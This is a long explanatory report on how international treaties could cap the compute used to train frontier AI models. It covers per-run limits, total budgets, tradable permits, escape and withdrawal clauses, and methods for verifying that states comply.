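# Escape clauses, price ceilings and tradable permits in international agreements capping frontier AI training compute

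## What a compute agreement limits and the four ways to make it flexible

An international compute agreement would be a treaty in which states limit the computation that developers use to train the most capable AI models. None is in force, but researchers have published drafts and outlines since 2023, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) classifies the enforcement measures in eight proposals. Most of this work concerns the limit itself and how to check it. As Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the terms for loosening or ending an agreement have had little attention, although governments would care a great deal about them before signing. Four such terms recur in arms control, trade law and pollution markets: tradable permits, price ceilings, escape clauses and withdrawal clauses.

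### Training compute, and why drafters chose it

A large AI model consists of weights, hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. To train the model, a developer runs data through it and has a computer repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in this process, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication). Chip makers advertise a different figure, a chip's speed in operations per second. Training a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability, may require 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026).

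A treaty can limit training compute in two ways. A *per-run limit* caps any single training run, while a *total budget* caps the combined compute of all covered runs over a period such as a year. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) both contain full draft treaty texts. Both drafts rely on limits per run or per model, with the ban starting at 10^24 FLOP. A permit is a right to use a stated amount of a total budget, so adding a permit market to these drafts would require adding a total budget first.

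The drafters are mainly worried about dangerous capability, and compute is only one of its three technical inputs, along with data and algorithms. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for regulating the hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Governments can withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. Large-scale training is also hard to hide, since it often takes thousands of chips in a power-hungry data centre. Officials can measure compute by counting operations, but they have no equivalent measure for algorithms.

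Then there is the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. These machines ship in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article by researchers who favour a pause. Nobody smuggles one of those quietly. (Finished chips are another matter, and Barnett treats smuggling as a serious gap.)

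A treaty could in principle ban dangerous capabilities directly, but according to Finke, nobody has a specification of capability levels that would hold up against a developer trying to get around it. Drafters settle for limiting compute and admit that it is an imperfect substitute. Miotti, for example, wrote in his treaty text that its thresholds are "imperfect proxies that will be updated over time".

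Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A tenfold reduction takes about two years at the slowest of these rates and less than seven months at the fastest. At the fastest rate, a limit that shuts out a dangerous model on the day of signature could admit an equally dangerous one before the first annual review. Developers can also shift effort from training to use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a model can make up for a smaller training run by sampling many answers or reasoning for longer before it answers. In the paper's illustration, the smaller run uses a hundredth of the compute.

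Researchers draw different conclusions from this. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) lists some who favour compute thresholds if governments implement them well, some who would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and some who would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. The last view seems right for domestic law, where an agency can follow up a threshold with tests. Rival states need something that both can count without trusting each other, and there are fewer alternatives to compute for that purpose. However, as algorithms improve, a compute limit has to come down to give the same protection, and flexible terms mostly loosen it.

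### Joining and complying

*Participation* is a state's decision to join an agreement and stay in it. *Compliance* is keeping to the terms while a party. A treaty can do well on one and badly on the other, and Finke's survey of older treaties has examples of both. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties, among them Russia, whose president Boris Yeltsin admitted to a violation. The remedies can also conflict, since intrusive inspections and heavy penalties help compliance and put off some of the states that would have to accept them. (Formal models treat the two decisions separately for this reason, among them the one in Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*.)

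An example with invented numbers shows how a strict cap can fail on either count. States A and B are rivals, and without a treaty each would use 10 units of training compute a year. The treaty allows each of them 6, with no trading, no exceptions and no lawful exit, so each gives up 4 units. A's annual cost of restraint is $0.25 billion times the square of the units it gives up. B's is $0.75 billion times the square, because its companies depend more on their next models. Giving up four units therefore costs A $4 billion and B $12 billion a year. Each state values the safety it gets from joint restraint at $10 billion a year, $7 billion of it from its rival's restraint and $3 billion from its own.

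A would gain $6 billion from the treaty, but B would lose $2 billion, so B refuses to sign. A won't hold back alone, because doing so would cost it $4 billion and bring it safety worth only $3 billion. The treaty fails even though the two states together would have gained $4 billion from it.

Now suppose that B's costs are lower at the time of signing, at $0.5 billion times the square of the number of units it gives up, or $8 billion for 4 units. B would gain $2 billion from the agreement, so it joins. It could still cheat by secretly using the 4 units. It would keep the $7 billion of safety from A's restraint and avoid the cost of its own. Suppose, though, that inspections and the threat of retaliation give cheating an expected cost of $8 billion. B would lose $1 billion by cheating, so it complies. Two years later, its developers find a way to get more out of each unit, which raises the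 cost of restraint to $12 billion.

| State B's choice (invented figures, net gain per year) | Restraint costs B $8 billion | Restraint costs B $12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out, with A also unrestrained | 0 | 0 |
| Join and comply | +$2 billion | −$2 billion |
| Join and cheat | −$1 billion | −$1 billion |

B would now rather have stayed out, but it has already signed. It can only comply or cheat, and cheating would hurt it less, even though the inspections haven't changed.

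### The four devices

**Tradable permits** change who uses the compute. The treaty divides the total budget into permits, and holders may sell them. Suppose B, which has high costs, buys one unit from A. A then gives up 5 units instead of 4, which costs it $2.25 billion more, and B gives up 3 instead of 4, which saves it $5.25 billion. On costs alone, any price between those figures leaves both better off, and total training stays the same. However, A may well mind that the extra unit goes to its rival, which these costs leave out. Carbon trading differs because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it.

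A **price ceiling**, which economists also call a safety valve, lets the total itself change. The regulator offers extra permits at a fixed price, in the pure version as many as anyone wants. No buyer will pay a private seller more than that, so the market price can't rise above the ceiling. Developers therefore know the most an extra unit can cost them, but nobody knows in advance how much training will take place. If a new method suddenly makes compute more valuable, developers use more FLOP instead of paying a higher price.

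An **escape clause** lets a party temporarily exceed its limit, under stated conditions, while remaining in the agreement. If B's costs jump, B could announce the overrun rather than hide it, the inspectors would stay, and the old limit would apply again at the end of the period. B need not pay to use the clause. A specified event triggers it, and who judges whether that event has occurred matters a great deal, because if B alone decides, B can exceed the limit whenever it finds the limit inconvenient.

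A **withdrawal clause** lets a party leave lawfully, usually after a period of notice, and so changes who is bound. Once B's costs have risen, withdrawing would return it to the zero in the table's top row, which is better for B than complying or cheating. Finke argues more generally that a state becomes more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. Finke considers the case of a state outside the treaty that acquires enough chips to catch up with the members, and would leave the clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of doing so. With only two parties, one withdrawal ends the agreement, since A has no reason to continue alone.

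### What flexibility may let through

Each of these terms can make joining less burdensome for a state like B. But the relief may consist of extra training, or of larger runs by whoever buys the permits, and the treaty exists to restrain training.

Exceeding a cap is often tolerable for a pollutant, because a country that emits too much one year can emit less the next and make up most of the difference. But a training run leaves a model behind. Barnett argues that other states might find it impossible to verify that a developer had deleted every copy, since the weights of the top open models take up only around one terabyte, and that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on a cluster of only a few. A single overrun, whether bought or excused, could therefore produce the kind of model the parties wanted to prevent, and tightening the cap later would not undo it.

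How bad an overrun is depends on where dangerous training begins. If the cap is far below that point, a modest overrun mainly reduces the safety margin. Scher and colleagues recommend conservative limits because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. But a lower limit is more burdensome to obey, which strengthens the demand for relief. It also matters whether the danger lies in the largest single run or in the sum of all runs. If it lies in the largest run, a permit market can do harm even if the total budget holds, because one buyer can collect enough permits for an enormous run unless a per-run limit also applies.

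A rigid cap can also let dangerous runs through, because it doesn't limit B's training if B refuses to sign. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. On that estimate, some flexibility could be quite valuable if it brought in a state that would otherwise stay out and if the extra training it allowed stayed outside the dangerous range. Nobody can yet measure whether the extra training would stay outside that range.

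### The political position in late 2026

The compute thresholds that governments have written into law so far impose duties on developers rather than forbidding training. Ansari's September 2026 survey includes the European Union's AI Act, which places additional obligations on developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, and a since-revoked American executive order that required reports above 10^26 FLOP. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described international proposals as being at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage". As of late November, governments had announced no binding cap.

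The United States and China are at least talking about AI. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to the official text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

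None of this covers training compute, and Trump has ruled out going much further. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, he said that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" ("super intelligence", his term for AI), according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Even the more hopeful forecasts don't predict a treaty. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), from June, predicts layers of technical exchange, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures.

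Some pressure for limits comes from the companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay in September that called for pacing frontier development. Trump rejected a slowdown within days, and Amodei himself concedes that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may be out of reach, as Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reported. The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House later that month is voluntary, according to the Associated Press. So is the French-led safety declaration that Anthropic, OpenAI and several governments endorsed in November, the subject of Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*

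The current proposal closest to a cap comes from a company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to commit to common limits that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has endorsed the idea, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026). The limits would bind firms rather than states, and Pachocki gave neither an initial limit nor a date. The only metric he named is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He also mentioned "other measurements" but did not specify whether they include FLOP.

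## Deciding what the cap counts

A compute treaty can cap the compute used in a single training run, the total used in a period, or the chips that do the training. Drafters have to choose among these before they turn to flexible terms, because parties can trade allowances under a total budget or a chip cap but not under a per-run limit.

### Runs, totals and chips

The per-run limit has a precedent in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite. The United States and the Soviet Union capped each underground nuclear test at 150 kilotons but did not limit the number of tests. A per-run limit on training likewise applies to each run separately, so a developer that stays well below it builds up no allowance to sell. If it could sell its unused headroom, the buyer would use it to exceed the limit, which is the one thing the AI agreement forbids.

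A total budget resembles the START treaty of 1991, which allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Neither side could sell its warhead allowance, but a total budget makes trading possible because one holder can use what another gives up without changing the sum.

A chip cap limits computing capacity. It can apply to the existing stock of chips, to annual production, or to the speed of a single cluster in FLOP per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes production quotas among the tools for a pause. Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit annual chip output. Producers could replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but no state could build up a stockpile to use after leaving the treaty. States could trade production quotas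 too, but the buyer would get machines that run for several years and for any purpose, whereas the buyer of a training permit gets a fixed number of operations.

Without other limits, a cap on the number of chips would have to remove nearly all the chips that run existing AI services to prevent training runs of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100s, the field's usual reference chip, would need two years to perform that much computation. At the same rate, a data centre with 10,000 of them would need little more than a day.

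### The limits in the published drafts

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found thresholds in four: those by Scher and by Al Ramiah, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). All four limit single training runs, and the comparison lists no total compute budget for any of them. The other four proposals concentrate on verification and leave the threshold open.

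| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training runs above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Ban on post-training above | 10^23 FLOP | none | none | none |
| Monitoring or licensing of runs from | 10^22 FLOP | none | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Ban on cluster speeds above | none | none | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^20 FLOP per second |
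| Monitoring or licensing of clusters from | 16 H100s | none | 10^17 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

The bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Miotti's own figure rose by the same factor in two years, from 10^24 FLOP in the 2023 draft treaty, which also proposed regulation from 10^21. The 10^25 in the second column is not clearly a ban. Al Ramiah and colleagues introduce it as a number that regulatory proposals often cite for triggering closer scrutiny, but Koopmanschap, a co-author of both papers, classifies it as a ban.

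The speed limits in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* restrict training more than they seem to. *A Narrow Path* limits a cluster to the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s at full speed, which would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Any developer on a normal schedule would hit that speed limit long before the run limit. *Keep the Future Human* allows ten times that speed, so the same run would take about four months.

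Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, propose the lowest threshold for a ban, 10^24. They chose it because they expect no dangerous models below it with 2025 algorithms, and because it leaves some margin for better algorithms. Developers had already exceeded it. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues regard setting a limit below existing levels as normal for arms control, since the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of capital ships.

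The lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, for post-training, restricts further training of models that already exist. Post-training normally means training after the initial stage, but the MIRI draft extends the term to any training on a model older than the agreement. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so a treaty can't stop people from using those models, but it can stop anyone from changing them much.

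Monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP, which is about a week's work for 16 H100s and more than a hobbyist would use by accident. Models of that size have so far appeared harmless. The treaty's technical body would test models from the monitored band to learn how much capability a given amount of compute can produce. It could also authorise runs above the ban threshold for purposes it considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars, unless the Executive Council objected.

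### Why a total budget needs a per-run limit

Consider an invented example, separate from the earlier one. One unit is 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy roughly 6,400 H100s for a year at half their advertised speed. Without a treaty, developer A uses 60 units a year and developer B, in another country, uses 40. The treaty sets a total budget of 60 units a year and a per-run limit of 5. (That run limit is half the ban in *A Narrow Path* and 500 times the one in the MIRI draft.)

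With the budget alone, total training falls by 40%. But if A buys all the permits, it can put 60 units into a single run. That is 6 × 10^27 FLOP, as much as A previously used for all its models in a year and six times the highest ban threshold in the table. Scarcity might encourage this, since a developer limited to less training may prefer one outstanding model to several ordinary ones. The treaty could therefore allow a larger run than either developer would otherwise have attempted, which matters if the danger depends on the most capable model.

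A per-run limit alone does not cap total compute. A can divide its 60 units into 12 runs of 5, B can divide its 40 into 8, and together they still use 100. The small runs may also matter, because developers learn from them how to train more efficiently, which makes the limit less effective.

With both limits in force, the budget covers at most 12 full-sized runs. Even if A bought every permit, it would still have no right to a run of 6 units. Trading permits can change who carries out the runs, but not how large a run may be.

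This works only if the limit applies to a model across all its training runs. Otherwise A can train a model with 5 units in December, declare the run finished, and start a "new" run on the same weights in January. Scher and colleagues partly close this gap with their lower limit on post-training, but their articles do not specify whether successive post-training runs on one model count toward one total. Their safeguard is that American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP in writing. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models use the cumulative compute behind a model for their strictest category, and a treaty would be safer with that method.

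The per-run limit also makes permits less valuable. If A wanted its 60 units mainly for a few enormous runs, it may have little use for a dozen small ones. If total demand fell below 60 units, the budget would no longer restrict anyone and the permits would be worth nothing. The per-run limit alone achieves most of what a treaty needs if its main purpose is to restrict the single most capable model. The reasons to add a budget are to slow the research that small runs support and to gain the flexibility of trading.

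### How better algorithms erode the cap

Suppose that each year developers need g times fewer operations to reach a given capability. Then t years after signing, a fixed limit of L operations allows a capability that would have taken L × g^t operations at signing. Scher and colleagues put g at 3, based on historical trends. After three years g^t is 3³ = 27, so the 5-unit limit in the example allows a model that would have taken 135 units at signing, more than the 100 units A and B together used in a whole year before the treaty.

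Barnett's range of estimates, from threefold to sixtyfold a year, makes an enormous difference over three years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 5-unit limit permits after one year | After three years | Limit that would restore the original protection after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 units | 135 units | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10 times | 50 units | 5,000 units | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
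| 60 times | 300 units | about 1.1 million units | 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP |

The last row is a calculation, not a forecast, since nobody knows whether such a rate could last three years. If it did, 16 H100s could complete the largest permitted run in under two days, and a treaty could hardly enforce a cap that low. Even at threefold progress, Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerously powerful. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think nobody should.

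Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals around two years of ordinary progress. Other gains need no training, so a limit on training can't restrict them. Miotti gives the example of new prompting techniques, which get more out of a finished model.

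Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. If those restrictions worked perfectly, g would fall to 1 and a fixed limit would remain effective. They expect some progress to continue anyway, so the limit still has to be adjustable.

The treaty could set a schedule for lowering the limit, for instance dividing it by three every year. The total budget would have to fall at the same rate, or the number of full-sized runs it covers would triple annually. Developers could plan around a schedule, and governments would not need to vote on each reduction. But negotiators would have to guess the rate of progress. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a schedule built for threefold progress would leave the limit 37 times too high after three years. If progress slowed, the limit would be stricter than necessary and governments would press for relief.

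Drafters have mostly preferred to let committees adjust the cap. Miotti would have the parties review the ban in Geneva at least once a year, and would let a future agency adjust it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly and use a broad set of capability tests to guide its decisions. The panel could adjust the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model had needed. It would leave a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want regulators to be able to act quickly, as the European Commission can when it updates the AI Act's thresholds without a full parliamentary vote.

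The MIRI draft has the fastest procedure. The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto.

The veto is a serious weakness because a single objection restores the old, looser limit, and a government whose developers have just found a better algorithm has a motive to object. A treaty could reverse the default by combining the two methods. The limit would fall each year by a scheduled factor unless the council unanimously agreed to hold it, so deadlock would tighten the cap. The technical body could also lower the limit faster after a breakthrough. Governments might not sign a treaty that tightens by itself, and they would probably want more generous exceptions in return.

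### Which operations count as training

Developers will probably move work into whatever category the rules leave out, and a narrow definition of a FLOP could create one. Chips calculate faster with short, less precise numbers than with long, precise ones. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, this would exclude training in the shorter 16-bit and 8-bit formats, unless the parties agreed on a conversion. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a developer gains nothing by switching to a shorter format. The European Commission counts every operation equally.

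The Commission's guidelines are far more detailed than the draft treaties, but they help determine which developers have extra duties and do not make any training run illegal. Developers must generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and their estimates may be off by up to 30%.

**Post-training and reinforcement learning.** Fine-tuning before release counts towards the Commission's cumulative figure. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring system grades them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights based on the grades. Both the attempts and the adjustments use compute, and the general rule appears to cover both. However, the Commission exempts the compute used to train a separate scoring model. Scher and colleagues name reinforcement learning in their definition of a training run.

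Counting post-training compute gets harder when another company does the post-training. Under the AI Act, a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. That spares small firms some paperwork, but it would make a poor treaty rule because three companies could each add 1.6 units to a 5-unit model, bringing it to 9.8, without any of them exceeding the one-third threshold.

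**Synthetic data.** Developers often use one model to write training material for another. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate this material if it is private, including any material the developer discards. It doesn't count the compute for publicly accessible material, because that material may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. In the example, if A spends 3 units generating private data and 5 training on it, the model counts as 8 units and exceeds the limit. If A publishes the data first, the model counts as 5 units and stays within it. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which seems to exclude data generation, although their inspectors would see the data and could refuse the run.

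**Distillation.** A developer trains a new model to imitate a "parent", usually a larger one. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent. Suppose A still owns a 40-unit model from before the treaty. A could use it to train a 5-unit successor, and the 40 units would not count. But counting them would prevent A from ever distilling the old model, however small the successor. For parents trained under the treaty, it would also count the same operations twice against the total budget. A better solution might be to treat distillation from any model above the limit as post-training of that model, with a low limit of its own.

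The Commission does not count compute that helps only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research and failed trials. This is reasonable for classifying one model, but in a total budget it would exempt the research that weakens the cap. Scher and colleagues do include large searches for good training settings in their definition of a training run. A treaty could count experiments toward the annual budget without adding them to the final model's total.

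**Inference.** None of these rules counts inference, the ordinary use of a finished model. Scher and colleagues explain that inspectors can tell whether someone is creating a new model far more easily than they can tell what an existing one is doing. In August 2025 they also thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much through use alone. That judgement can go out of date quickly, and they accept that once a model can cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI research, a treaty has to control its use as well. If inference counted toward the training budget, every chatbot reply would use up permits that could otherwise go to research. A chip cap covers inference because it limits everything the chips do, which is a good reason to keep one alongside the limits on training.

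## Checking how far compliance can be verified

The flexibility a compute treaty can offer depends partly on what inspectors can measure. Their easiest task would be to find a training run above the per-run limit, because under most proposed limits such a run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. Measuring total compute use is harder because inspectors have to add up even small jobs across every site. Telling training from inference is harder still, because the same chips do both. Judging a developer's safety measures is hardest, because there is no meter for them.

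A per-run ban only requires inspectors to find large runs. Permits require them to meter total use and to separate training from inference, because only training needs a permit. A price ceiling doesn't add to the inspectors' work, since the regulator knows how many extra permits it has sold. Under an escape clause, inspectors have to measure whichever limit the party is exceeding. If the treaty also weighted permits by risk, so that a well-protected run used up fewer of them, inspectors would have to do all of this and also check how well each run is protected.

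| Term | Find runs above the limit | Meter total use | Separate training from inference | Judge safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run ban | yes | no | no | no |
| Escape clause from a per-run ban | yes | no | no | no |
| Tradable permits, with or without a price ceiling | only if a per-run limit also applies | yes | yes | no |
| Escape clause from a total budget | only if a per-run limit also applies | yes | yes | no |
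| Permits weighted by risk | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A withdrawal clause works without any measurement, though the remaining parties would want to know how many chips the departing state has.

Risk-weighted permits depend on properties of models that are hard to verify. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and the techniques for examining a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything to another state. Inspectors could check, now or soon, that a developer had run certain safety tests and followed a declared protocol. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that someone would still have to show that passing the tests meant the model was safe. A treaty could therefore reward developers for completing agreed tests without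 ensuring that their models were safe.

### Tracking chips and inspecting buildings

In a chip registry, the manufacturer gives each advanced chip a unique identifier at the factory and enters it in a shared record. Later holders report when they install, move, sell or scrap the chip, and inspectors compare the chips in a data centre with the record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which grades 20 mechanisms by readiness, rates registries "near-term", meaning they still need engineering work but no fundamental research.

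Response times can also help to prove where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The same taxonomy cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Chips that developers have already bought are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch assigns another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, which leaves about 3.4 million with smaller companies or unknown holders. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could reduce the number of unexplained chips to around a million. In the previous section's invented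 example, one unit of training occupies about 6,400 H100s for a year. A million chips of that speed could therefore perform about 156 units a year, against a treaty budget of 60. This is an upper bound because it assumes that one secret project uses every unexplained chip.

Governments have begun to collect some of the necessary information. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an opinion piece, describes American rules from January 2026 that require bank-style identity checks on chip buyers and their customers. The rules came with a plan to sell certain chips to China, so they were not a first step towards a treaty, but a registry could use the same data.

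Inspecting a declared data centre needs no new technology. Inspectors count the chips, compare their identifiers with the registry, install tamper-evident cameras and read the electricity meters to estimate roughly how much computing took place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates both physical inspection and coarse power monitoring as deployable today. It gives the same rating to cloud companies' billing records, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long. These records cover only the company's own customers. Inspections take a lot of labour and provide continuous monitoring only if the inspectors stay.

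Inspectors also have to look for undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers can still find most sites of 10,000 H100s or more, chiefly by satellite, if the owner isn't hiding them. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. The 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. If a state tries to conceal a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

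The implications for a treaty depend on where it sets the limit. A site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 units of training in a year, so it would need more than three years to exceed the example's 5-unit limit. But 1.6 units is 160 times the ban threshold in the MIRI draft. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the treaty lowers its 5-unit limit to match, then after three years the same site could reach the lowered limit in about six weeks.

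### Checking what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask the developer for a record of the training run and recompute parts of it. Repeating the entire run would be expensive and would prove little because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs that start from different random numbers end with different but equally valid weights.

Short stretches are easier to check. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data the model processed in between. It gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each save, so that nobody can change the record later without the inspector noticing. The inspector chooses some intervals at random, starts from the saved weights, repeats the computation and compares the result with the next save. If a fraction f of the intervals is false and the inspector checks n of them, the probability of choosing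 at least one false interval is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 5 percent false, 60 checks give a probability of about 95 percent, however long the run was. (This assumes that repeating a false interval always exposes it.)

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a method that combines fingerprints with occasional reruns. The method added little work for the developer, but they tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, and frontier models are hundreds of times larger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies proofs of training as still requiring research and development.

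Reruns show whether the declared work is genuine, but not whether the chips did anything else. To check for undeclared work, Baker and colleagues propose adding up the declared work and comparing it with the site's total computing, which inspectors can estimate using sensors such as power meters. Inspectors would then investigate any mismatch. Researchers still need better models of how much power a given job should use before this comparison can be precise.

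Distinguishing training from inference may require examining each chip more closely. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring a chip's memory for changes to the weights, since training changes them repeatedly. They thought this method might take up to three years to develop. Electrical measurements have advanced faster, because updating the weights leaves a recognisable pattern in the current a chip draws.

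In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models that were new to it.

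*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), published in late November, tested the opposite approach. Kimpson gave the software recordings of permitted work only, and it raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had placed among ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. This is progress, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had noted in April that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use.

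Treaty inspectors would have to repeat this result on a far larger scale. If probes on 10,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Combining the readings should reduce that number, because a large run occupies many chips at once, but Kimpson tested only one chip and a model of only 168 million weights. The method also needs complete and honest recordings of the permitted work. A single meter for the whole building would be cheaper, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that such a meter can mistake inference for training.

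### Counters on chips, and people

Metering would be more direct if the chips counted their own operations. The regulator would send each chip a signed licence for a set number of operations, the chip would subtract each one it performed, and it would slow down or stop when none were left. This would suit a permit market, since a sale could move part of the allowance from the seller's chips to the buyer's. H100s already contain counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults rather than to prevent an owner from lowering the reading.

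A more ambitious design puts a second processor next to the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) describes how such processors could issue receipts for the data a chip had processed and the computations it had run on them. An inspector could follow the receipts from the initial random weights to the finished model. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge open problems, such as preventing anyone from bringing in uncounted computation disguised as training data.

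*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert views on hardware verification between states ranged from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

Some evidence of compliance comes from people, and collecting it could start soon. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, although nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal group. Staff interviews and ordinary espionage have similar strengths and weaknesses. These methods matter even more if a treaty restricts research into better algorithms, because that research may involve few chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*,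 Scher (2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms for checking research limits, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

Combining verification methods can make a violation less likely to go undetected. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers: security features in chips, taps on the network between them, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If three of these each missed a violation 30 percent of the time and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it less than 3 percent of the time. The chance would be higher if their failures tended to coincide, as they could if every team worked from the same incomplete list of sites.

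| Method | Main use under a treaty | Grade in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Checking declared sites for large runs | Deployable now |
| Cloud companies' records | Metering their customers' use | Deployable now |
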